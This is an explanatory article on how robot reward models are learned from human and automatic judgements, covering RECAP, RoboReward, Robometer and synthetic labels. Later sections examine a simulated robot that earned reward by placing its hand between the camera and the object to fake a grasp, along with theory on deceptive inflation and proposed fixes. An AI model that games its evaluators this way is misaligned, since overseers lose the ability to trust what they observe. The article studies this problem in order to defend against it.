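Practice more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for making espresso and for folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The baseline was the same model after it had learned from demonstrations of the task. The success rate was above 90% on every task except folding varied laundry, which the researchers tested on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

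Some of this improvement could have come from the operators' corrections rather than the success marks, so the team used no corrections in one experiment on folding T-shirts and shorts. Two rounds of 300 attempts increased the number of items folded per hour by 50%. Assembling boxes took more data, with 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections in each round. Output fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

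A stricter definition of success also changed how the robot folded. The team placed a T-shirt so that the earlier policy often folded it wrongly, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. No one had to demonstrate the right fold again or write a formula for the collar's position.

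Amin and colleagues also used the same recordings to train policies in two other ways. One gave more weight to imitating actions with a high advantage and largely ignored the rest. The resulting robot was fairly reliable but much slower. The other, a version of the common policy gradient method proximal policy optimisation, needed tight limits on each update to remain stable and did not perform well. The recordings came partly from policies that RECAP had already improved, which should have helped both methods slightly.

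### Labels for the quality of the movement

The reward in π∗0.6 measures how soon the robot will succeed, so it penalizes a rough movement only if the movement slows the robot down or leads to a failure. Chen and colleagues object to this, and use the same kind of label with the more detailed reward they built from 100 human comparisons and GPT-5.5's scores. Their program splits each attempt into 1.6-second pieces and compares each piece with others that began from a similar camera image. It gives a positive label to the pieces in the top 30% by reward. Successful and failed attempts can therefore each contain both positive and negative pieces.

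The team applied this to Gemini Robotics On-Device, a Google model whose weights are not public. Users can send training data to a fine-tuning service and get back an adapted policy, but cannot change the training algorithm. Labels still work because users send them as part of the training data. The policy began with two hours of demonstrations per task. After two rounds of practice, with 100 attempts per task in each, the humanoid succeeded almost every time. Unlike Christiano and colleagues, the team trained the reward model once and kept it fixed for both rounds.

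*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to a different model, GR00T, for humanoid robots in shops. As in π∗0.6, human corrections always get a positive label, and the value function is used only to label training data, so it does not slow the robot down during operation.

These methods still need a lot of human work. Wagenmaker and colleagues list reward signals and scene resets among the requirements of DSRL, and Amin and colleagues say RECAP relies on people for marks, corrections and resets. For the T-shirt with the collar facing up, 1,200 attempts of up to 200 seconds each could take up to 67 hours of robot time. Each attempt needs a success mark, and someone has to lay the shirt out again before the next one.

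## Reward models shared across many robots and tasks

Cabi and colleagues needed a separate reward network for each task, such as stacking or inserting a USB key, and each network needed its own reward sketches, usually of hundreds of episodes. A shared reward model takes a recording together with a written instruction, such as "pull the drawer out", so people can use one network for any task they can describe. If it works on a new task, nobody has to judge attempts at that task before the robot starts training.

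These models usually start from a *vision-language model*, a large network trained on images or video together with text. It can already connect the word "drawer" with images of drawers, so engineers only have to *fine-tune* it, or train it further, on robot videos with scores. The videos must cover many robots, rooms and objects, and paying people to judge tens of thousands of them would be expensive. Developers therefore generate most of the scores automatically and use human judgements for a small part of the training data and for checking the result.

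### How RoboReward gets its grades

The models in *RoboReward* learned from 45,072 examples, each with a video, an instruction and a grade from 1 to 5. Only 7,337 of the grades, about 16%, came from people: the team converted evaluators' scores from RoboArena to the 1-to-5 scale. Most of the other videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. Because a demonstration is meant to show how to do a task, the team gave each one a 5.

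A network trained only on demonstrations could simply learn to answer 5. To get lower grades, the team made artificial failures from the same videos by cutting them short or changing the instruction. If the robot puts a pepper in a pot, the video shows a success for that instruction, a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". Software wrote the new instructions in four steps:

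1. GPT-5 mini, a general model from OpenAI, received one frame per second of the video and described what the robot did.
2. GPT-5 mini planned instructions for which the video would deserve a 1, 2, 3 or 4.
3. Qwen3, a smaller language model from Alibaba, wrote one instruction for each grade.
4. GPT-5 mini checked the results against the rubric and rejected sets that did not fit.

This process is too slow to score a robot while it practises. The team therefore used the examples to fine-tune two versions of Alibaba's vision-language model Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion weights, which can grade a video in one pass. The resulting models, RoboReward 4B and 8B, largely learned to reproduce GPT-5 mini's judgements.

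The team chose grades because, in its simulated test, policies learned faster from a network's predictions of progress than from its predictions of success. Policies learned well from the simulator's own success marks, which were correct, but the network couldn't predict those marks well enough. This is plausibly because a network that gives a near miss a 4 is almost right, whereas one that wrongly marks it a success gives a failure the full reward.

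### Comparing 22 models

The *RoboReward* team measured 22 vision-language models, including its own two, by their *mean absolute error*:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat{r}_i - r_i|$$

Here $r_i$ is the correct grade for video $i$ and $\hat{r}_i$ is the model's grade. If the correct grades for three videos are 5, 3 and 1 and a model gives 4, 3 and 3, its errors are 1, 0 and 2, and its mean error is 1. If the five grades were equally common, a model that always gave 3 would have a mean error of 1.2.

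The next table shows seven of the models. The overall figure averages 23 groups of recordings, and RoboArena is one of them.

| Model | Overall error | RoboArena | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
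| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

RoboReward 8B came first, ahead of general models that are probably much larger. But GPT-5 mini helped create and check many of the test examples as well as the training examples. Only one person checked each test grade, and that person could see GPT-5 mini's reasons for the grade. This may have favoured GPT-5 mini and the models that learned from its labels.

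The results on RoboArena, where people gave the original scores, are consistent with such an advantage. GPT-5 mini did no better there than Qwen3-VL 8B before fine-tuning, although it was far ahead on the other groups. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL 8B lowered its error by 0.23 on the other groups but by only 0.08 on RoboArena. Some of the difference could have another cause, such as the kinds of failure in RoboArena, which real policies produced. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 test examples but counts for only one twenty-third of the overall figure, so the ranking depends mostly on the other groups.

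A model with good average results can also do poorly on particular robots. GPT-5 had an error of 0.28 on one set of household-task recordings and 1.37 on another robot's tabletop tasks. RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.39 on a two-armed robot handling towels, for which it had only 161 training examples. A shared model therefore needs testing on the robot that will use it.

### RoboReward as the reward for a real robot

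In the experiment with the toy monkey and the drawer, the *RoboReward* team also replaced the human success marks with grades from two automatic judges. Neither task was in RoboReward's training data. The arm practised with DSRL for the same number of steps whichever reward it received. These are the numbers of successes in 20 test attempts:

| Source of the reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
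|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 1 (5%) | 2 (10%) |
| Person | 15 (75%) | 18 (90%) |
| RoboReward 8B | 10 (50%) | 16 (80%) |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 2 (10%) | 9 (45%) |

With RoboReward 8B, the arm improved greatly on both tasks without anyone judging its practice attempts. Rewards given by people led to better results on both, but each result comes from 20 attempts, so the differences of five and two successes could be due to chance. RoboReward's lead over Gemini on the monkey task is less likely to be due to chance.

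Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data and intended partly for estimating progress. It still made mistakes that a person would easily notice. It gave a 5 to an attempt where the drawer stayed shut, a 2 to one where the drawer opened, and a 5 to one that ended with the monkey hanging above the towel. When asked to describe the video of the shut drawer, it identified the objects correctly but reported that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled.

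The two models' mean errors differ by only about a quarter of a grade, much less than the robot results might suggest. One reason may be that mean error does not distinguish between many small mistakes and a few serious ones. For example, if 100 failed attempts all deserve a 1, a model that gives every one a 2 has a mean error of 1 but still ranks them below a success. A model that gives 75 of them a 1 and 25 a 5 has the same mean error, but it rewards a quarter of the failures as highly as a perfect attempt. Still, in the team's simulations, lower error generally went with better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

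### Three outputs from one network

A grade for the final state gives no reward during the attempt. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained a shared model that scores each moment. It starts from the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3-VL and has three outputs:

- *Progress* is a number from 0 to 1 for each frame. It depends only on the frames so far, so the robot can use it while an attempt is still going on.
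- *Success* is the chance, at each frame, that the robot has completed the task.
- *Preference* is the chance that one of two videos carries out the instruction better than the other.

When a robot practises, the network's progress output serves as the reward and its success output determines when the episode ends. The preference output mainly helps improve the network during training. For a demonstration, the progress label can simply rise in equal steps from start to end. A failed attempt is harder to label because the robot may come close, drop the object and start again, so someone would have to judge its progress frame by frame. A comparison only requires judging that the failed attempt is worse than a successful one, which is easy.

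Liang and colleagues built these comparisons from existing recordings, without asking people for new judgements:

| Comparison | Preferred video | Other video |
|---|---|---|
| Different outcomes | A successful attempt at the task | A failed attempt at the same task |
| Different tasks | A video of the task in the instruction | A video of another task |
| Rewinding | Part of a demonstration playing forwards | The same part playing forwards and then backwards, or only backwards |

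Where a dataset has scores for partial success, the attempt with the higher score is labelled as the better one. In comparisons between tasks, the video of the other task also gets a progress label of 0 throughout, so that the network learns to give no credit for doing the wrong task well. In rewound videos, the progress label falls as the video plays backwards. The network always receives eight frames from each video, because otherwise it might learn to judge an attempt by its length.

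The team trained Robometer on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with some videos of people. The original datasets still included human judgements, such as RoboArena's scores and the labels that separate failures from successes. The researchers also watched ten recordings from each source to find when the task was usually complete, because operators often stop recording some time later. Without this correction, the network would learn to rate a finished task as slightly incomplete.

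Robometer's preference output processes both videos together, so it can compare details directly. The Bradley-Terry formula requires a separate score for each video. When the researchers tried it, the resulting model was worse at ranking attempts.

Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well a reward model ranks attempts. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order, 0 if right and wrong orders are equally common, and −1 if every pair is reversed. On new recordings from three universities, Robometer scored 0.64, which would mean about 82% of pairs were in the right order if no attempts tied. RoboReward 4B scored 0.50 and RoboReward 8B scored 0.47. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's data, so both the training method and the additional data seem to have helped.

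The comparisons helped even without failed attempts. A version trained on successful recordings to predict only progress scored 0.31, and adding the preference output raised the score to 0.54. Adding failed recordings raised it further, to 0.64.

### Practising with Robometer

Liang and colleagues also used Robometer to train a real arm that started with the ready-made policy π0. The arm had to take a bowl from a crowded dish rack and put it on the table, and it practised with DSRL for about 45 minutes. It succeeded in 20% of attempts before practice, 85% after practice with Robometer's reward, and 55% after practice with RoboReward 4B's. People reset the scene but did not judge the practice attempts. Each percentage comes from 20 test attempts, so chance could account for some of the gap between the final counts of 17 and 11 successes.

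Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to *wrong-object failures*, in which the robot acts on an object other than the one in the instruction. They report that RoboReward often gave such attempts its highest grade, which rewarded the wrong behaviour and ended the episode before the robot could reach the bowl. They do not give a count of these errors. RoboReward's training examples did include videos of robots handling the wrong object, but these were evidently not enough to prevent the problem.

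This experiment may also have put RoboReward at a disadvantage. RoboReward learned to give one grade to a whole episode, but here its grades also served as the reward during an attempt and determined when the attempt ended. Repeated checks give a model more chances to report success wrongly. If a model does so in 1% of checks and its mistakes are independent, a single check at the end would misjudge about one in 100 failed episodes. With a hundred checks per episode, the model would report a false success in about 63 of those 100. Real mistakes are not independent, but a model that decides when to stop still needs a lower rate of false successes than one that grades finished videos.

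The difference was larger on a longer task, in which the arm had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. A vision-language model divided the task into these two stages, and the reward model determined when to move to the second. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Marking the first stage as complete too early is especially harmful here, because the robot then tries to put the lid on an empty pot.

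The researchers also tested Robometer with stored data. For two tasks on a small arm absent from Robometer's training data, they mixed good and poor demonstrations and trained policies by offline reinforcement learning. Robometer's reward led to success rates averaging 2.4 times those from the better of two alternatives, RoboReward and a success-only reward. In another test, they used Robometer to search unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot for useful examples of stirring a pot and opening a drawer. Policies fine-tuned on these examples succeeded in 65% to 70% of attempts, compared with at most 15% for policies that used other search methods.

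Robometer works from a few frames of video, so in a long task it can miss an important event or fail to retain it. It also receives no force measurements, so it may not detect that a gripper is slowly crushing a tomato until the damage is visible.

### Five kinds of score

RoboReward's grade and Robometer's progress estimate can both serve as a reward, but they measure different things. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues (November 2026), sorts 114 methods into five families by what their output measures. It covers only methods that draw on large pretrained models, so it leaves out the original networks of Christiano and colleagues and of Cabi and colleagues.

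Suppose a robot has to put three blocks in a box. It has put in two and then knocks one out. The last column shows how an accurate model from each family would respond.

| Family | Question | Example of an output | When the block falls out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | RoboReward's grade for an episode | The task is still not done. |
| Absolute progress | How far along is the task? | ProcVLM's score from 0 to 1 | Progress falls from 0.67 to 0.33. |
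| Relative | Which is better? | Robo-Dopamine's signed change between two moments | The change is negative. |
| Temporal value | Which stage is the robot at, and how well is it going? | RynnValue's estimate of the seconds left | The time left rises, perhaps from 6 to 12 seconds. |
| Hybrid | What happened, and on what evidence? | Robometer's progress, success and preference | Progress falls and success stays near 0. |

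Systems from earlier sections also fit into these families. The video-matching method of Yang and colleagues estimates absolute progress, and the separate criteria of Torne and colleagues produce relative scores. The value function in π∗0.6 belongs to the temporal value family because it predicts what the current policy will achieve. If that policy is good at picking up fallen blocks, the predicted value may hardly change when a block falls out of the box, even though the box now contains fewer blocks. Someone who mistook that value for a measure of progress would conclude that the network had failed to detect the fall.

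Several models in the survey are newer than RoboReward and produce their scores in different ways. ProcVLM writes out the remaining steps before estimating progress. This can help it check for the right object and destination, but a wrong plan can produce a smoothly rising score for the wrong task. When Robo-Dopamine 2.0 compares two moments, it also uses the history of the attempt. VLAC-Cut explains why progress rose or fell, and cuts a recording into parts to keep or discard. Flora-Rewarder grades the whole episode and also rates the quality of individual actions. AnyviewMeter adapts Robometer to several cameras.

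General models have also improved. In a benchmark that Liang, Lin and colleagues published with the survey, GPT-6.1 Sol ranked finished attempts more accurately than any specialised reward model. The order of models in RoboReward's comparison, which included none later than 2025, is therefore already out of date.

### What synthetic labels leave out

Automatic labels can teach a reward model only the distinctions that the labelling rule makes. The simplest rule is that later frames show more progress. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took videos from 24 sources and labelled eleven evenly spaced frames in each video with progress values from 0 to 1, without any human scores. They used these labels to train three models, one to compare two frames, one to estimate progress, and one to determine whether the task is complete.

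The progress model's answer was within 0.2 of the label for 51% of frames, compared with 42% for the same network before fine-tuning. Its average error was 0.30. If the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven labels, always answering 0.5 would have come within 0.2 for 45% of them, with an average error of 0.27. A constant answer would be useless as a reward, but in simulation the model's progress reward improved the policy more than either of the other two rewards. On four real tasks with two kinds of robot, giving more weight to actions with higher progress scores worked better than ordinary imitation. So labels based on time can be useful even when a network predicts them poorly.

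Part of the difficulty comes from the labels. They keep rising when an operator pauses for ten seconds, and even while the operator drops a cup and picks it up again. Someone drawing a reward sketch would leave the curve flat during the pause and lower it when the cup fell. RynnValue's estimate of the time left has a related problem, since a slow operator and a fast one produce different labels for the same scene. Its developers reduce the model's reliance on timing by varying which frames it receives and shuffling their order.

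Synthetic failures add some of what is missing, but Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that each method teaches its own narrow lesson:

| Synthetic failure | What it teaches | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A video that runs backwards | Undoing the task lowers the score. | A cup that falls and rolls away looks nothing like a cup rising neatly back into the gripper. |
| A video that stops early | Unfinished work earns partial credit. | The robot may carry on and ruin what it has done. |
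| A video with a different instruction | The score depends on the instruction. | The robot may do almost what it was told, but put the cup on the wrong plate. |
| A simulated attempt with added errors | Some physical mistakes lower the score. | Real robots make mistakes that the engineers did not think of. |

Real failures also include small faults in quality and safety that these methods seldom produce. A robot might complete the task but scrape a plate along the table, or grip a glass so close to the rim that it nearly slips.

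Most of these labels also contain little information about *how* the robot should do a task. RoboReward gives every demonstration in Open X-Embodiment a 5, and Robometer's labels rise from 0 to 1 whether a demonstration is clumsy or graceful. Torne and colleagues' judges had preferences about speed, smoothness, hygiene and damage to the toast. A network cannot learn such preferences from the order of frames or from a change of instruction, unless the original vision-language model already captured them to some extent. For a task like grasping a ball *gently*, a shared model may therefore be good at recognising a grasp but poor at detecting whether it was gentle.

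When another model supplies the labels, the reward model can learn its mistakes. If both make the same mistake, their agreement looks like evidence that the answer is right. More labels from the same source will not reveal the problem, but judgements from people who have not seen the model's answer can.

### Human judgement after the move to shared models

People now judge fewer attempts at each new task, but they can fine-tune a shared model to make it more accurate for a particular setting. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Robometer on RoboFAC, a collection of about 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections. Training a small set of additional weights, which takes only one graphics card, raised Robometer's ranking score from 0.44 to 0.79. The same fine-tuning of the original Qwen3-VL model gave a score of only 0.07, so Robometer's general training made the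 new examples far more useful.

People also carry out the final test of whether the robot can do the task, however its reward was produced. In the experiments with RoboReward and Robometer, each policy was tested on 20 new attempts. A person may also need to help during practice if the robot gets stuck. Reward-DAgger, another system in the survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues, uses Robometer's scores to decide when to ask for human help, so a person can step in without watching every attempt.

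## When the camera misleads the human judge

In most of these systems, people judge the robot only by what a camera has recorded, which can mislead them. In 2017, OpenAI reported a case in which people judged video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it appeared to grasp the object without holding it.

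The account is a few sentences and a short animation in the blog post that announced the work of Christiano and colleagues. Their paper doesn't mention the case, and none of its eight simulated robot tasks involves grasping. OpenAI did not publish how often the judges mistook the false grasp for a real one, how many comparisons they had made by then, or how well the robot grasped after the researchers changed the picture. The case shows that this failure can happen, but not how common it is.

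*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes this case among 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. Most of the accounts are new and come from the researchers involved, but the listed source for this one is the blog post. The paper adds the explanation that people saw the robot from only one perspective.

The false grasp earned a high reward, so training made it more common. This would have happened even if the policy had no information about the judges or the camera. OpenAI says such policies "trick the evaluators", but the robot did not need to intend anything.

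### Why more judgements from the same camera do not help

A false grasp is much easier to find by accident than a real one. Suppose a ball is in the middle of a space 20 centimetres across in each direction, and a camera looks straight into the space. If the space is divided into one-centimetre cubes, the hand can be in 8,000 places. Only one is at the ball, but about ten are directly between the ball and the camera. Random movement will put the hand in one of those about ten times as often as at the ball, and a hand in front of the ball doesn't have to close its fingers properly to look as if it is holding it.

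Suppose a judge compares a clip in which the robot's hand is between the camera and the ball with one in which the hand is clearly to the side. The first looks like a grasp, so the judge prefers it. The reward network learns to score such clips highly because it is trained to match the judge's preferences. Testing the network on held-out comparisons will not reveal the problem, because the people who judged them saw the same view and made the same mistake.

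Asking more judges would help if their mistakes were random. If each judge had a 10% chance of pressing the wrong key, the majority of a hundred judges would almost certainly be right. But when the picture hides the gap between hand and ball, all hundred are likely to make the same mistake.

Giving the network better sensors doesn't solve this either if the human judgements stay the same. Even if the network received the exact positions of the hand and ball from the simulator, it would still learn to reward a hand five centimetres in front of the ball as much as one holding it, because people's answers did not distinguish between them.

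### A theory of judging from partial views

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically and cite the robot hand as an earlier example. In their model, a judge watches a video and considers what might really have happened. The judge then values the episode at the average reward over those possibilities:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

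Here $s$ is everything that physically happened in the episode, and $O(s)$ is what the judge saw of it. $B(s' \mid O(s))$ is the probability the judge then gives to a possible course of events $s'$, and $G(s')$ is the true total reward for $s'$. A policy's true value, $J$, is the average of $G$ over its episodes, and its apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}$, is the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. If the same events always look the same to the judge, ordinary training with unlimited comparisons leads to the policy with the highest apparent value.

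The judge can be wrong about an episode in two directions. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or zero if it does not. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that a policy has a higher apparent value and a larger average overestimation error.
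- *Overjustification* means that a policy has a smaller average underestimation error but a lower true value. It gives up some reward to make its good work visible.

Neither definition refers to intentions, so a policy can show deceptive inflation without any aim to deceive.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the human judge must overestimate the first policy more on average than the second, underestimate it less, or both. Let $J_{\text{obs}}$ be how good a policy looks to the judge and $J$ how good it truly is. For any policy, $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. This difference is larger for the policy that looks best, because it has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one.

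### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Holding the ball at the end of an episode is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0. When the hand covers the ball in the video, the judge thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot is holding it, and so values the episode at 0.9. There are three possible policies:

- *Grasp* picks up the ball in 60% of episodes, with the hand covering it, and visibly misses in the rest.
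- *Cover* never picks up the ball. In 95% of episodes it puts the hand in front of the ball, and in the rest it visibly misses.
- *Show* picks up the ball and turns it towards the camera, which leaves the judge in no doubt. It sometimes drops the ball while turning it, so it succeeds in only 57% of episodes and visibly fails in the others.

The last column gives the apparent values for a more suspicious judge, who thinks there is only a 50% chance that the robot is holding a covered ball.

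| Policy | True value | Apparent value, trusting judge | Apparent value, suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Cover | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Show | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Training with the trusting judge leads to deceptive inflation, because it favours Cover, which never grasps anything, over a policy that succeeds 60% of the time. With the suspicious judge, training leads to overjustification, because it favours Show, which gives up three successes in a hundred to remove the judge's doubt. The preference changes from Cover to Show when the judge puts the chance that a covered ball has been grasped below 60%.

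At any level of trust above zero, the judge ranks Cover above Grasp, because Cover produces the same picture more often. At zero trust, the judge gives neither any credit and still ranks Show first. Warning judges about false grasps can therefore stop them from preferring Cover, but it cannot make them rank Grasp first. An engineer might be quite happy with Show, since a slightly lower success rate may be acceptable in exchange for evidence that the robot is really holding the ball.

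The example assumes that the judge trusts a covered ball equally whichever policy produced it. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if judges knew which policy they were watching and could work out its consequences perfectly. The judges would then value Cover at zero, however good it looked.

### Correcting for what judges believe

If engineers knew how a judge interprets an unclear picture, they might be able to correct for it. In the example, the trusting judge's comparisons show that a covered ball is worth 0.9 when a visible miss is worth 0. That figure is a mixture of two values:

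$$0.9 = 0.9 \times v_{\text{held}} + 0.1 \times v_{\text{hidden miss}}$$

A value of 1 for a held ball and 0 for a hidden miss fits this equation, but so does 0.9 for both. We cannot tell which pair of values is right from further comparisons between such pictures. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*, and show that it can be large enough to make a very bad policy look optimal.

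Other recordings can remove the ambiguity. If the judge has also compared some of Show's episodes, those answers establish that a held ball is worth 1, so a hidden miss must be worth 0. The reward network can then learn the difference if its own inputs, such as finger positions or forces, distinguish a held ball from a hidden miss.

The correction still works if the engineers are slightly wrong about the judge's beliefs, but not if they are very wrong. If they assume 80% trust instead of 90%, they will calculate that a hidden miss is worth 0.5, and Cover will score 0.48, still below Grasp's 0.60. If they assume 60%, a hidden miss appears to be worth 0.75, and Cover wins again with 0.71.

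Lang and colleagues tested the correction on two very small simulated problems in which an assistant installs software and a program simulates a user who sees only a log. In one problem the assistant could hide error messages, and in the other it could fill the log with unwanted detail. Ordinary training did not find the best policy in any of four settings. Training that accounted for the user's beliefs found it in three, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. The researchers knew the simulated user's beliefs exactly, but engineers would have to estimate the beliefs of people watching a robot, which may differ from one judge to the next.

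### Depth cues and extra cameras

Giving judges a better view is usually simpler. OpenAI added thick white lines to the simulated scene to make depth easier to estimate, and reports that this solved the problem in that case. Such lines can show that the hand is too close to the camera, but they are less useful for checking whether a hand that has reached the ball is gripping it or only touching it.

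A second camera can show what the first one misses, and real robots often need one. In RRM-Bench-1K, the benchmark Liang, Lin and colleagues published with their survey, over a third of single camera views give only partial or insufficient evidence of whether the robot did its task.

Most of the evidence that extra cameras help comes from reward models, not human judges. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) tested whether a model could classify 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk as successes, partial successes or failures. The model was right 83.9% of the time with one view and 92.8% with several. Two older models that used a single view were right less than 40% of the time, mainly because they lost track of objects that were blocked from view.

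How a model combines the views also matters. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested five models that have a separate input for each camera. All five detected changes in progress better with a poor main view and two other views than with a good main view alone. Another model, Flora-Rewarder, received the views as tiles in a single picture and did not improve.

A simple alternative is to score each view separately and take the average. *RMTL* (2026) does this with six fixed cameras, because the gripper may hide a cube from some of them. The six scores can differ a lot for the same moment, and their average changes more smoothly during an episode than any single camera's score. In *AnyviewMeter* (2026), averaging two cameras on three real tasks raised a model's ranking score only slightly, from about 0.85 to 0.87. The test recordings were successful demonstrations, some reversed or frozen partway,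 so none showed a robot that had learned to exploit one of the cameras.

Averaging scores across cameras can hide a mistake that only one camera shows. If five views appear to show a grasp and are scored 1, and the sixth shows a gap and is scored 0, the average is still 0.83. A person who watches all six videos can recognise from the sixth that the grasp failed, but this takes longer. All six cameras may also miss what is happening between the robot's fingers, which is one reason to put a camera on its wrist.

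### Changing the viewpoint during training

Another option is to vary the camera from one episode to the next, so each judgement still requires only one view. In 2025, students at Stanford tested this on a simulated arm that had to bring its gripper to a red target. Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 scored the pictures in place of a human judge.

Before the policy was trained, the learned reward's scores were compared with the gripper's real distance from the target. The correlation was 0.6 when the gripper was beside, above or below the target in the camera's view, but −0.2 when it was in front of or behind the target, so the scores were no use for judging depth. The trained policy then made the same kind of mistake as OpenAI's robot. More than 80% of its final positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight, and it reached the target in only 7% of attempts.

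The students then used a front view in half of the simulated copies of the task and a side view in the other half. Success rose to 41%, and 95% of attempts ended within about two and a half times the distance that counted as success. Using two views helps because all positions along one camera's line of sight through the target look similar from that camera, but the lines of sight from two cameras cross only at the target.

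Varying the camera would help in the invented example too. If half the clips came from a side camera that showed the gap, Cover's apparent value with the trusting judge would fall from 0.86 to 0.43, below Grasp's 0.54. This works only if the policy cannot detect which camera is in use. If it could, it might learn a separate false grasp for each camera. The students tested only a reaching task, with few training runs, so their result gives little evidence about whether changing viewpoints would help a judge recognise a firm grip.

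### Touch and force

Sensors in the fingers can detect contact that no camera shows. Calandra, Owens and colleagues (2017), in *The Feeling of Success*, measured how much this helps in predicting whether a grasp will hold. A real arm made 9,269 attempts to lift 106 different objects. Each of its two fingertips had a soft gel pad with a small camera behind it that recorded how the gel changed shape. After the fingers closed but before the arm lifted, a network had to predict whether the object would still be in the gripper two seconds after the lift. These were the results on objects that the network had not seen before:

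| Information | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Chance | 61.8% |
| Colour camera | 68.8% |
| Depth camera | 73.2% |
| Touch | 75.6% |
| Touch and colour camera | 77.8% |

The touch sensors' accuracy exceeded chance by about twice as much as the colour camera's. The depth camera also did better than the colour camera, which suggests that ordinary pictures lack some useful information about distance. Even the best combination of sensors was wrong more than a fifth of the time, but predicting whether a grasp will hold is harder than checking whether the hand is holding anything now.

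The researchers also relied on touch for that check. A program labelled most attempts by checking whether fingertip images taken after the lift showed the object still in the hand, and people corrected some unclear or wrong labels. A hand that was only in front of an object would have failed this test. However, the sensors' gel tore and needed replacing, and Calandra and colleagues suspect that this made one finger's readings less useful than the other's.

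Touch data can also provide a reward throughout an attempt. *TaRL* (2026) learns a reward from touch recordings of demonstrations and uses it to train policies on four simulated tasks and two real ones. The reward can encourage a firm grasp or a push in the right direction, and it still works when the object starts in a different place. Adding a reward learned from video improved the results further.

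Combining touch with human judgement makes sense because touch sensors can also mislead. Fingertip sensors may respond to the wrong object, or to the table if the robot presses its fingers against it. Engineers can show the force readings next to the video, or give no reward for a grasp unless both fingers detect contact. The second method needs a hand-written rule, but a much simpler one than a formula for the whole task.

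A robot can also produce better evidence by moving. After each grasp attempt, Kalashnikov and colleagues' robots opened the gripper over the bin and compared pictures taken before and after it opened. If the gripper had been empty, the bin would have looked the same in both.

### Letting judges say they cannot tell

Judges can report a poor view if the interface allows it. Christiano and colleagues left out a pair when a judge pressed the "can't tell" button, but their instructions for the Atari games asked people to avoid the button unless they were truly confused.

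A "can't tell" button would probably not have prevented the false grasp, because a judge who thinks they can see a grasp has no reason to press it. Leaving out unclear pairs also creates a gap in the training data. The network still scores hidden positions, based on whatever it learned from other clips. If those scores happen to be high, the policy will move towards positions that people cannot judge, and "can't tell" answers will not stop it.

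Christiano and colleagues used a rule that partly addressed this in their pendulum-balancing task, where the pendulum could move off the side of the screen. If judges could see in one clip that the pendulum had not fallen, and could not see it in the other, they were to prefer the first. This makes hiding less rewarding than visible success. For grasping, though, a similar rule could penalise good grasps in which the hand naturally covers the object, and so encourage overjustification.

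Automatic judges cannot yet usefully signal that the decisive view is missing. None of the 27 that Liang, Lin and colleagues tested could do so.

Lang and colleagues suggest combining many easily collected judgements from partial views with a few that take more effort but are based on full information. On a real robot, somebody could walk over and check whether the hand is holding the ball. A few checks are enough to expose a policy whose grasps are all false, because if 90% of apparent grasps were real, the chance of finding three false ones in a row would be one in a thousand. If only one apparent grasp in fifty is false, it would take about 150 checks to have a 95% chance of finding one.

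## When the reward network misjudges what the robot does

With the false grasp, the network learned a mistake that the judges had made. A reward network can also misjudge the robot's next attempt even if people judged every recording correctly, because it learns from past behaviour and then has to score behaviour that the policy has only just found.

Suppose people have judged 1,000 recordings of an arm that is learning to lift a ball out of a basket. In one recording, the arm squeezes the ball against the side of the basket. The judges count this as a failure, but the reward network scores it as highly as a lift. The network scores the other 999 recordings correctly, so its accuracy is 99.9%. But because the squeeze earns a high reward, the policy learns to do it more often. If the squeeze appears in 80% of new attempts, the network misjudges 80% of them, even though its weights haven't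 changed.

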